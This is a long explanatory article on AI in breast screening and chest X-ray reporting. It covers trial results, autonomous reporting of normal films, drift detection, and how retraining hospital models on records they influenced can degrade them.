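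The check is slow and needs a lot of women. MASAI screened its last participants in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared more than three years later. A programme that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers. If worse reading raised that to 22, the increase would be about as large as the normal year-to-year variation.

The other two studies were published before enough time had passed to assess interval cancers. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days and left interval cancers to a later analysis. The Danish study followed women for at least 180 days, which the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald considered too short to assess missed cancers, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Interval cancer rates also don't establish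 whether women live longer. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (2025) found no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival.

### PRAIM's safety net

Using a score to assign a scan to one or two readers affects how many labels it gets. In PRAIM, the software could also lead a radiologist to change a label. When a radiologist using Vara's viewer judged a scan unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared with the suspected area marked on the image. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

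Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. In the AI group, 3,959 of the 260,739 scans were suspicious enough to trigger it, and radiologists saw the warning on 2,233 of them. They changed their decision on 1,077. Of the women in those 1,077 cases, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer, 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

The paper states that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of many of them, but two radiologists read each scan, and for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of the two used Vara's viewer. The other may have spotted some of the cancers without the warning.

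This form of influence is easier to study than that of a score radiologists see from the start, because the radiologist first commits to a judgment on the images, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. Engineers can compare the first and final decisions later only if the hospital stores both. Otherwise, the 1,077 changed decisions look the same as suspicions that radiologists formed on their own. Even the first decision wasn't fully independent in PRAIM, because radiologists could see which scans had the normal tag, and a missing tag was a hint.

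The warnings can change labels only from negative to positive, and only on scans that the model already scores highly. As with a moderation queue, a new model would therefore learn little from the extra positives about the cases that the old one missed.

The normal tag could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with the tag. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have found about 36. This would be expected if the tag made some radiologists less careful, a possibility that experiments with deliberately misleading AI have tested more directly. But the numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned. The AI group's radiologists also recalled women with tagged scans slightly more often, 1.2% compared with 1.1%, which does not suggest that they had stopped looking.

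Nobody yet knew the outcome of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected. Some rejections spared women an unnecessary recall, and others may have left a cancer undiagnosed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

Other programmes hide the AI result from the radiologists who read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any scan above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it. Such a system can still catch cancers that people overlook, and every scan gets two human judgments that the software has not influenced. However, it saves no initial readings unless the software also replaces one of the radiologists.

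### Retraining, years of use and new radiologists

In all of these studies, radiologists worked with a model that had learned from other data. MASAI used the same version of Transpara throughout. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM, but never with data from the study. None of the studies tested the retraining loop, in which a new model learns from the reduced number of readings and then decides who gets a second reader.

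Retraining might go well. AI-supported screening in MASAI found 29% more cancers than standard screening, so a new model would have more positive examples to learn from, each confirmed by a tissue sample. It would mainly lose second opinions on low-scoring scans, nearly all of which are normal.

Retraining too soon could put wrong labels in the training data. All 82 interval cancers in the AI group followed a scan that counted as normal. If signs of cancer were visible in 31% of those scans, as in the Swiss review, engineers who didn't wait for the registry would train the new model on about 25 scans that show cancer but are labeled "no cancer". These are few among 53,000 scans, but they are concentrated in the kinds of cancer that both the software and the radiologists had trouble seeing. Waiting two years would correct many of these labels, but the scans would be older.

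Scores can also shift without any retraining. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10, but only 7.2% of scans in MASAI scored that high, so roughly 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than the calibration implied. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software in the British National Health Service. The researchers connected the software to 12 working sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the data differed from the earlier test data. A programme that routes scans by score would need to watch for such changes for as long as it used the software.

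The radiologists in these studies had not worked with the software for very long. Women joined MASAI over 20 months, and the Danish figures cover 11 months with AI. Even so, the radiologists' behaviour may already have been changing. After the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the detection rate was 20% higher in the AI group than in the control group, and by the end of the trial it was 29% higher. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had got used to the software and trusted it more, though the difference could easily be chance. More trust helps while the software is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could itself lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

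The radiologists had also learned their job before the software arrived. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The Danish programme gave its single readings to 19 senior breast radiologists. A radiologist who trains with the software will see its score on every case from the first day, and will get little practice at finding cancers in scans it scores as low risk. At 50 scans an hour, a pace Lång and colleagues use in their estimate, a radiologist reading only scans with scores from 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours.

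## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in the Swedish, German and Danish breast screening studies. Some chest X-ray software instead picks out the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and issues the final report on them without a radiologist. The hospital then has no human label for those X-rays, just as a platform has none for posts that no moderator reviews.

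Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain the appeal of automated reporting. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. If software cleared even some of the normal X-rays, radiologists would reach the others sooner.

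### ChestLink and the rules on unread films

In March 2022, a program called ChestLink became the first medical imaging software with regulatory approval to make diagnoses on its own, according to its Lithuanian developer, Oxipit (2022). Its CE mark permits its sale throughout the European Economic Area. When ChestLink classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the patient's report. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Oxipit estimates that this could automate 15 to 40% of a department's daily reporting.

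Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs the software on the hospital's old films, sometimes a couple of years' worth, along with the radiologists' reports on them, to estimate how many normal films it could clear. The company then checks its performance at the site before letting it work alone, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. The trade publication MedImaging reported that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 films under supervision at pilot sites before it was approved.

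These checks depend on an archive of human reports that includes normal films. A hospital that had used ChestLink for five years would have no recent human reports on the films ChestLink had cleared, so it could not use those films to test a successor in the same way.

Most accounts of ChestLink's use come from the company that makes it, Oxipit. According to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, the software can report on 40% of healthy patients' X-rays at the city polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania. Oxipit says that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has also adopted it. At another clinic Oxipit describes, ChestLink reports healthy X-rays without a radiologist, while a companion program compares radiologists' reports with its own findings and flags disagreements for a second look.

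An academic case study, *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology*, describes a hospital where about 45% of chest X-rays are normal and an algorithm can automate the reports on about a fifth of those, or about 9% of all the hospital's chest X-rays. None of these accounts establishes how many chest X-rays go unread by a radiologist across Europe. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026), which may bring ChestLink to more hospitals.

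Nash and colleagues wrote that same month that reporting X-rays no human has read remains illegal in the UK, because radiation regulations require a human operator to sign off each report. In the United States, two decisions by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2026 concerned more limited tools. The agency gave an Aidoc program that drafts preliminary report text a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). It also cleared a DeepHealth program that marks suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). In November, Sectra said only that it was planning for FDA clearance of "selected applications".

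Breast screening may be moving the same way. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that in September Vara, whose software PRAIM tested, received European certification to report normal mammograms without a radiologist's review. If that news report is accurate, the scenario Eisemann and colleagues called fictitious is now permitted.

From January 2025, software in a pilot at a Singapore polyclinic sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and the patient's doctor could act on a normal result at once. A radiologist still reported every film, usually by the next day for those sorted as normal, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*. The pilot gave doctors faster results and kept the human labels, but it saved no radiologist time.

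### What the software would have cleared in Denmark

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 adults at four hospitals in Denmark's capital region in January 2020. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies the tool as ChestLink. Three chest radiologists labelled every film to provide the reference standard. They judged 429 films normal and 1,100 abnormal, and classed 617 of the abnormal films as critical.

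ChestLink would have cleared 120 of the 429 normal films. That is 28% of the normal films but only 7.8% of all films, because most of the films were abnormal. Among outpatients the share was 11.6%, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). ChestLink would also have cleared 10 films that the panel judged abnormal, or about one in 13 of all the films it cleared. Only one of the 10 was critical. It showed a faint opacity from pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

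Radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones in the reports they wrote during the patients' ordinary care. ChestLink identified 99.1% and 99.8%, respectively.

This comparison favors the software, which reached its high sensitivity by leaving 309 of the 429 normal films (72%) for a radiologist. A radiologist who flagged the same share of normal films would also miss very little. Radiologists also leave some findings out of their reports on purpose, such as an old scar that the patient's doctor already knows about, but the panel would have counted it.

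The miss rate for critical films is also very uncertain because it is based on a single miss. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on these films runs from 99.1 to 99.9%. If a hospital took 23,000 such X-rays a year from a similar mix of patients, about 9,200 would be critical, and the software could report about 9 to 83 of them as normal.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, compared software with radiologists more fairly by testing both at the same sensitivity. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the software's output, labelled films of 1,961 patients taken at four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. This time, a film with only minor findings from a list drawn up beforehand counted as "unremarkable". The radiologists labelled 730 films unremarkable and 1,231 "remarkable". The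 tool was probably not ChestLink, since another developer, Harrison.ai, lists the study as evidence for its own products.

The table shows three possible settings. The number of remarkable films cleared and the shares in the last three rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Sensitivity setting | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable films cleared (of 730) | 179 | 344 | 385 |
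| Remarkable films cleared (of 1,231) | about 1 | about 12 | about 25 |
| Share of all films cleared | 9% | 18% | 21% |
| Share of cleared films that were remarkable | 0.7% | 3% | 6% |
| Share of films left for radiologists that were unremarkable (37% before) | 31% | 24% | 22% |

The ordinary reports missed 158 remarkable films, for a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to miss the same number, its misses were more serious. A radiologist who did not know whether the software or the report had missed each finding graded 27 of the software's misses as critical, compared with 14 of the reports'. A miss was critical if, for example, the radiologist would have phoned the patient's doctor immediately about the finding.

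The software made as few critical misses as the radiologists' reports only at a sensitivity of 95.4%, where it missed about 57 films. Roughly a quarter of its misses were critical, compared with one in 11 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that this difference arises because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. He concludes that software reporting alone must be more sensitive than a radiologist to avoid lowering the standard of care.

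Totals like these don't measure how many patients would be worse off, because that depends on whether a radiologist would have caught what the software missed. RSNA gives an example of each case. The software missed a faint rib fracture at every setting, but the original report had missed it too, so clearing that film would have changed nothing. The software also missed a tumour in a 67-year-old woman at the 98% setting, though it flagged her film at 99%. Her radiologist had noticed the tumour and sent her for a CT scan.

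Most patients in these studies were hospital patients, but the case for reporting films without a radiologist is strongest in primary care, where more films are normal. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, found that 88% of a sample of films from British general practices and outpatient clinics were normal. In a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care films, which Oxipit summarises, ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and cleared 36.4% of the normal films, or about 18% of all films. In that study, 4,451 films were normal according to the original reports and 4,644 according to a panel that reread them. Nash and colleagues note that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, so any such result depends partly on how the researchers defined normal.

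The Danish and Finnish studies were retrospective. The researchers ran the software on old films, so it affected nobody's care. The two Danish samples may share patients because they come from the same month. Plesner told RSNA that hospitals should test one of the suggested settings prospectively before using the method widely. Nearly two years later, Nash and colleagues were still calling for prospective testing in every population and setting where hospitals plan to use such software.

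Such a trial would need a way to find missed disease. In breast screening, researchers can count interval cancers from a registry. Doctors use chest X-rays to look for everything from a misplaced catheter to lung cancer, so no single registry would show everything the software missed. Nash and colleagues expect that doctors' and patients' reports of harm will not be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

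### Radiologists' reports as training labels

Radiologists' written reports guide patient care and also supply labels for training software. Large collections of chest X-rays, such as CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, have labels that researchers extracted from these reports by text mining. A program searches each report for the names of findings and records whether the radiologist confirmed each one, ruled it out or was unsure. For example, "No pleural effusion" becomes a negative label for fluid around the lungs. A radiologist who writes an ordinary report therefore labels the X-ray for several findings without extra work.

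Newer models still depend on these reports. *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026) describes a report-writing model that researchers evaluated on public collections of hundreds of thousands of X-rays with their clinical reports. The American imaging company SimonMed (2026) is testing a model trained on more than 5 million X-rays paired with reports.

Developers also test models against labels mined from reports. In one British evaluation, researchers compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 reports that a text-reading program had classified, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

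Labels mined from radiologists' reports also repeat the reports' omissions. In the 2023 Danish study, 299 of the 1,078 abnormal films had reports that were not classed as abnormal, so even a text-mining program that classified every report correctly would have labelled those films normal. Reporting films without a radiologist therefore removes human labels that already contained many errors.

When software clears normal films, developers have fewer human descriptions of normal and nearly normal chests for training later models. This is an inference from how developers build training sets, and none of the studies above measured the effect on a later model. The effect would probably be small at first, because hospitals have millions of old reports on normal films and healthy anatomy doesn't change. Radiologists would also still have read three quarters of the unremarkable films at the 99.9%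 setting in the 2024 study.

But the normal films that radiologists still read would be those the software did not score as clearly normal, perhaps because the patient was old, had an unusual build or could not stand up straight. At the 98% setting, unremarkable films would fall from 37% to 22% of those that radiologists read. A model trained only on the remaining reports would be given too high a proportion of diseased films and would learn normal anatomy mainly from people who look slightly abnormal. Engineers could correct the proportions by adding old films, but those would come from older X-ray machines and earlier patients.

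SimonMed's results suggest that local reports are valuable for training. When the company trained its model further on more than 150,000 examinations from its own clinics, sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while specificity fell modestly. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much normal films contributed compared with abnormal ones.

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the films that software has called normal. They intend this as a safety check, but it would also supply the missing labels. A hospital would have to mix the selected films into the ordinary worklist and hide the software's result to keep those labels independent. This audit would need fewer readings than one in content moderation because errors are more common. At the 99.0% setting, 1,000 cleared films would include about 35 remarkable ones.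 One radiologist would miss some of them, since ordinary reports missed 13% of remarkable films in the 2024 study and these would probably be among the harder ones.

The hospital would also have to record which reports software had written. Otherwise text mining would turn those reports into labels too, and the next model would learn from the previous model's output.

### Detecting change without fresh labels

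A hospital with few human readings could instead monitor the X-rays themselves for signs of change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this using the arrival of COVID-19 in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, next to Toronto. Their model detected 14 kinds of abnormality, and they had adapted it to the hospital system with 10,000 X-rays from early 2016.

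The researchers compared two kinds of warning. The usual one is a fall in accuracy, which they measured by the AUC averaged over the 14 findings. This requires a correct answer for each film, which they extracted from the radiologists' reports by text mining. The other kind requires no labels. A program compressed each film into 512 numbers summarising its appearance, and these were combined with the classifier's 14 scores. A statistical test then compared 500 recent films with 500 earlier ones, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. A result counted as a warning if a difference that large would have had a probability below 5% had nothing changed.

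The AUC stayed roughly level throughout the first wave of COVID-19, but the test on images and scores detected the change, after a delay, and also the end of the wave.

The AUC may have stayed level because the model's average performance really was unchanged, even though the patients had changed. The model had no category for COVID-19, but it could still correctly report a cloudy area in the lungs of a patient who had the disease. The label-free test shows that films look different, but it doesn't show that the model is making more mistakes. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines this distinction and what action is justified when signals conflict.

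Averages can hide a real decline, however. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites in the sample, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more. Labels mined from text can also change when the mix of patients does. The researchers cite evidence that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, which could cause a text-mining program to make more errors if a hospital began treating more of them.

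The most dangerous case for software that reports alone is a new disease that it classifies as normal. The classifier's scores might then hardly change, so any warning would have to come from comparing the images. But this method works best for large changes. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues increased the share of certain patients by 5 to 50%, using 4,000 films in each set. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it detected only increases of 30% or more. In the 100,000-case example, the new kind of positive made up 0.2% of cases, far less than the smallest change they tested.

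Small hospitals would also wait a long time for a result. With sets of 500 films, the test never detected even a 50% increase in male patients, and with 4,000 films it needed a 40% increase. Leiden would collect 4,000 new films in about nine weeks, but the Singapore polyclinic, with 300 to 450 a month, would need about nine to 13 months. Testing more often would produce more false alarms, because the researchers did not adjust the 5% limit for repeated tests. A hospital that ran a separate test every week would expect two or three false alarms a year.

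Kore and colleagues suggest using such alarms to decide when to collect fresh human labels. That is a sensible way to use scarce readers, provided that radiologists also read some films at random when there is no alarm. After an alarm, somebody has to look at the films, because no reliable automatic method can identify what caused the change. At Trillium in 2020, more films showed the typical signs of COVID-19, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The researchers write that both changes were obvious to radiologists.

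## Hospital models retrained on records they have influenced

When a hospital's patients change, as Trillium's did in 2020, leaving its old model alone has risks. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) mentions a hospital that temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because the pandemic had changed the pattern of alerts. A hospital can retrain its model on recent records, but once the model is in use, some of those records come from patients whose care it has influenced.

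The most direct evidence on what happens when hospitals retrain models on records those models have influenced comes mostly from simulations. Researchers take real records, change some labels the way they think a deployed model would have, retrain a model on the result, and measure how much worse it gets. The early studies used blood tests and vital signs from intensive care, not images.

### False alarms that become labels

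*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example in which a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. The doctors believe it and give painkillers instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then shows a correct prediction, and the next model learns from it. In this setting, only false positives (wrong predictions of death) can change a label. If the model wrongly predicts survival for a patient whom no treatment could save, the patient gets treatment and still dies.

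The researchers used records of 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died. In the main experiments, the researchers set the first model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors as likely to die. The model then scored a new batch of patients. Whenever it flagged someone who had survived, a simulated clinician accepted the prediction with a set probability, called trust. If the clinician accepted it, the patient's label changed from "survived" to "died". The researchers retrained the model on the altered records, reset the threshold to bring the recorded false positive rate back to 20%, and tested the model on separate patients whose labels they had not changed. They then repeated the cycle with the next batch.

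When the clinician accepted every prediction, the true false positive rate rose with each update. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a batch includes 900 survivors. The model flags 180 of them, and under full trust all 180 enter the records as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20% of those, the engineers have to lower the threshold until the model catches another 144. It now flags 324 of every 900 true survivors, or 36%, while the records still put the rate at 20%. If retraining doesn't change how the model ranks patients, and the engineers set the threshold using only the newest batch, the rate follows this rule:

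next true rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × trust × current true rate

If the clinician accepts every false alarm, the rate rises from 20% to 36%, then 49%, then 59%, and eventually approaches 100%. If the clinician accepts half of them, it levels off at 33%. Adam and colleagues combined old and new records when they reset the threshold, so their loop ran more slowly, but they also found that a sceptical clinician limited the damage.

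The ranking of patients never changes in this example, so the AUC doesn't change either. Similarly, when the researchers used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed stable while false positives multiplied. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this increase. With a more complex model, the AUC got worse too. A version trained on records up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one updated on clean labels, but better than one updated on altered labels.

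The choice of training records also made a large difference. False positives rose least when the researchers kept the original training data, whose labels predated the model. Retraining on the past year alone was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for this hospital because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record-keeping software.

They also tried to repair the data by discarding doubtful labels before each update. Dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged came closest to an ideal method that removed all the incorrect labels and no others. Dropping a random selection of the patients recorded as deaths worked nearly as well. Dropping only the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident did worse than the random selection. However, dropping all flagged patients improved the AUC in this dataset even without a feedback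 loop, so its success may not carry over to other hospitals. With this method, the only new deaths left to learn from are also the ones the model failed to predict.

Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis, and it is hard to believe as an account of intensive care. In a batch of 1,000 patients with 100 expected deaths, the first round of full trust in the model would add 180 deaths, and any hospital would notice its death rate nearly tripling.

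The simulation is more plausible where wrong labels cause no visible harm. If a platform's software removes a post without review and engineers later use the removal as a label, trust in the software is 100% by design, and every wrongly removed post that nobody appeals becomes a training example of a violation. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Adam and colleagues studied only hospital records.

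### Warnings that prevent the outcome

A model can also damage its future training data when doctors act on its correct warnings. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this label inversion. Suppose that 100 patients arrive with test results that often precede death, and 60 of them would die under ordinary care. The model flags all 100, doctors watch them more closely, and 20 of the 60 survive as a result. The records now show 40 deaths, and the 20 patients whom the warning saved look the same as false alarms.

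A model retrained on these records would learn that such test results carry a 40% risk of death instead of 60%. If doctors act only on risks above 50%, the next patients with the same results would get no warning, and the death rate would return to 60%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this danger "updating away useful signals".

The model would also look worse even before retraining, because the share of its warnings followed by a death would fall from 60% to 40%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, warn that an algorithm that affects its surroundings can be a major source of bias in its own evaluation. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, make the same point about any intervention that changes the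 outcome a model predicts. A hospital could avoid the bias by withholding the warnings for a random group of patients, much as MASAI's control group had no AI scores. But if the warnings save lives, withholding them would cause some patients in that group to die.

Vaid and colleagues simulated label inversion using 130,000 intensive care admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess and the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York. They varied the effective intervention rate, the share of correct warnings that lead doctors to prevent the outcome.

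In the first scenario, retraining, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one, simulated its use in the next and then retrained it. They always chose a threshold that caught 90% of deaths in the data used to set it, so any damage appeared mainly as lower specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, one round of retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from 504 to 657.

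The fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%, which is at the severe end of the results. According to I.M. Matters' summary of the version published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, losses ranged from 9 to 39% after one retraining. Averaged over all the retrainings in the same experiment, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 20%.

Prevented deaths probably did not cause all of this loss, either. Raising the effective intervention rate from 5% to 50% prevented ten times the share of deaths but lowered average specificity by only 0.07, to 0.41. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk got less attention and died, which may explain part of the pattern.

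In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 expected deaths, a 5% effective intervention rate would prevent four or five deaths. At a specificity of 0.44, the model would clear 396 survivors, so neglect would cause about four deaths. Those few deaths could matter a great deal, because the patients have low scores and the threshold has to drop a long way to catch them. The comparison model's description as "laboratory conditions" suggests that it had no neglect. If so, neglect accounts for some of the loss at the 5% rate, though probably not all of it, since Vaid and colleagues say that models deteriorated with little or no neglect.

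In the second scenario, using one model damaged another that was trained later. A hospital first used a model that warned of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. It later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. The kidney model prevented 18 of those deaths at a 5% effective intervention rate and 185 at 50%. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 without the kidney model's influence to 0.58 at the 5% rate and 0.54 at the 50% rate. The AUC again fell less, from 0.86 to no lower than 0.83.

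The third scenario involved no retraining. Models for kidney injury and death ran at the same time, and the researchers assumed that when doctors acted on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other model's prediction became invalid. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, this invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions. At 75%, it invalidated 5,841 and 6,962. These numbers follow fairly directly from the assumption. In practice, giving a patient extra fluids may not change the risk of death enough to invalidate the death prediction.

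Discarding data from patients whose doctors had acted on a warning corrected only part of the damage, and it made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates in the second scenario. This remedy was the closest to the one that worked best for Adam and colleagues. Adding a marker to show that doctors had acted on a prediction did not fully correct the damage either, because the retrained model relied too heavily on the marker. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports the same conclusion from the published version. Both remedies require hospitals to record which predictions doctors act on. Without that record, engineers might have to discard data from every patient the model ever flagged.

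### Corrupted labels and prevented outcomes

These simulations describe different errors. A corrupted label is wrong about the case, as when a radiologist accepts a false mark and reports a tumour that isn't there. When a warning prevents a death, the record correctly shows that the patient survived, but not what would have happened without the warning.

| | Corrupted label | Prevented outcome |
|---|---|---|
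| Model's answer | Wrong | Right |
| What people do with it | Record it as their own | Act on it and prevent the harm |
| Label in the record | Positive, so the model looks right | Negative, so the model looks wrong |
| Model's apparent accuracy | Too high | Too low |
| Likely risk estimates after retraining | Too high | Too low |
| Way to get the missing answer | An independent judgment of the same case | None for that patient |

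If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The label recording the death is accurate, but the death makes the model's mistaken prediction look correct.

Corrupted labels are a greater concern than prevented outcomes for classifiers in moderation and medical imaging. Vaid and colleagues point out that label inversion cannot affect a diagnostic model, because treatment can't change what a patient already had when the scan was taken. Deleting a post doesn't change whether it broke the rules either, so an independent reviewer can still check the label in both cases. Prevented outcomes matter for models that predict the future, including any that a hospital later trains on patients it treated with the help of a diagnostic model.

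### CHARTwatch in Toronto

Both simulations depend on guesses about how doctors respond to a model. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, replaces some of those guesses with observations from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, a model called CHARTwatch has warned staff there when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The team had to decide whether to retrain it.

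Researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts as they occurred and later reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers tracked responses ranging from rereading the chart to starting treatment, and found that these were associated with whether clinicians agreed with the alert.

Clinicians rejected a third of the alerts, so they did not show the full trust assumed in the 2020 worst case. But the association doesn't show that the alerts caused the actions. A doctor who agrees that a patient is getting worse might have ordered the same tests anyway, and an alert that the doctor already expected probably changes less. The share of alerts that prevent harm can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the alert.

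The researchers then modelled retraining at effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. They considered 10% the closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, the AUC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, although the losses added up over time. If five retrainings each lowered the AUC by the full 2%, it would fall by about a tenth in total.

That is much milder than the 9.5% fall in AUC after one retraining in Vaid and colleagues' example, even though the assumed intervention rate was twice as high. The models, patients and assumptions all differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause, and neither figure should be treated as typical of hospitals.

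The AUC may also understate the decline in performance, since it stayed level in the 2020 logistic regression experiment while false alarms multiplied. George-Alexandru Adam, who led that study, also co-wrote this one.

Colacci and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reduce the damage by removing the records of every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate. This removes the patients whom an alert may have saved, but also the genuine false alarms. Suppose that 60 of 100 alerted patients stay well, ten because of the alert and 50 because they were never in danger. Dropping all 60 would remove the 50 examples that would best teach the next model to avoid false alarms.

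### AI-written reports and images as training data

The closest equivalent for imaging concerns software that writes reports or generates images, rather than classifiers. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real medical data and used it to produce a synthetic dataset. They trained the next model only on that dataset, and repeated this for four generations. Each new model started from the same general-purpose model, so errors could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

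In one experiment, a small language model was trained on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports. By the fourth generation, its vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample of reports the researchers checked, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

Another model generated reports from 9,781 real X-rays. Every generation used the same images, but the later ones were trained on their predecessors' reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96% at first to under 1% by the fourth generation. Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to nearly zero. The share of reports that read "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality rose from 13% to 40%. Average report length stayed at about 68 words, so checking length would not have revealed the decline.

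The results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, are harder to interpret. The abstract lists it among the findings that vanish, and sensitivity for it fell from 82% to 30%. But He and colleagues also report that the models identified it in 95% of images by the fourth generation, up from 34%, while classifying 95% of the images as normal. Probably nearly every report contained "no pneumothorax" and one of the counts treated the phrase as a positive finding.

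In a third experiment, the researchers trained an image generator on 5,534 real chest X-rays and then on its own output. Signs of pneumonia became rarer in the generated images, and the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%. Classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic images also had a lower AUC than classifiers trained on 5,000 real ones, by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures. This comparison is the part of the study most relevant to classifiers, but hospitals don't normally file synthetic X-rays in patients' records, so the risk is mainly to developers who use them to enlarge a small dataset.

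### How realistic the all-synthetic generations are

No hospital would discard all its human-written reports before each retraining. He and colleagues acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual, and they tested mixtures of real and synthetic reports. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting real text. After four generations without real data, perplexity was 39 times its starting level. When a quarter of each training set was real, it was about 1.5 times the starting level. Enlarging the synthetic dataset raised perplexity.

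Even so, a quarter real data was not enough to restore variety. Models trained on that mixture used only 43 different words in their own reports, or 93 when the researchers also selected the most realistic synthetic reports and the most unusual real ones. The researchers conclude that at least half to three quarters of the data may need to be real.

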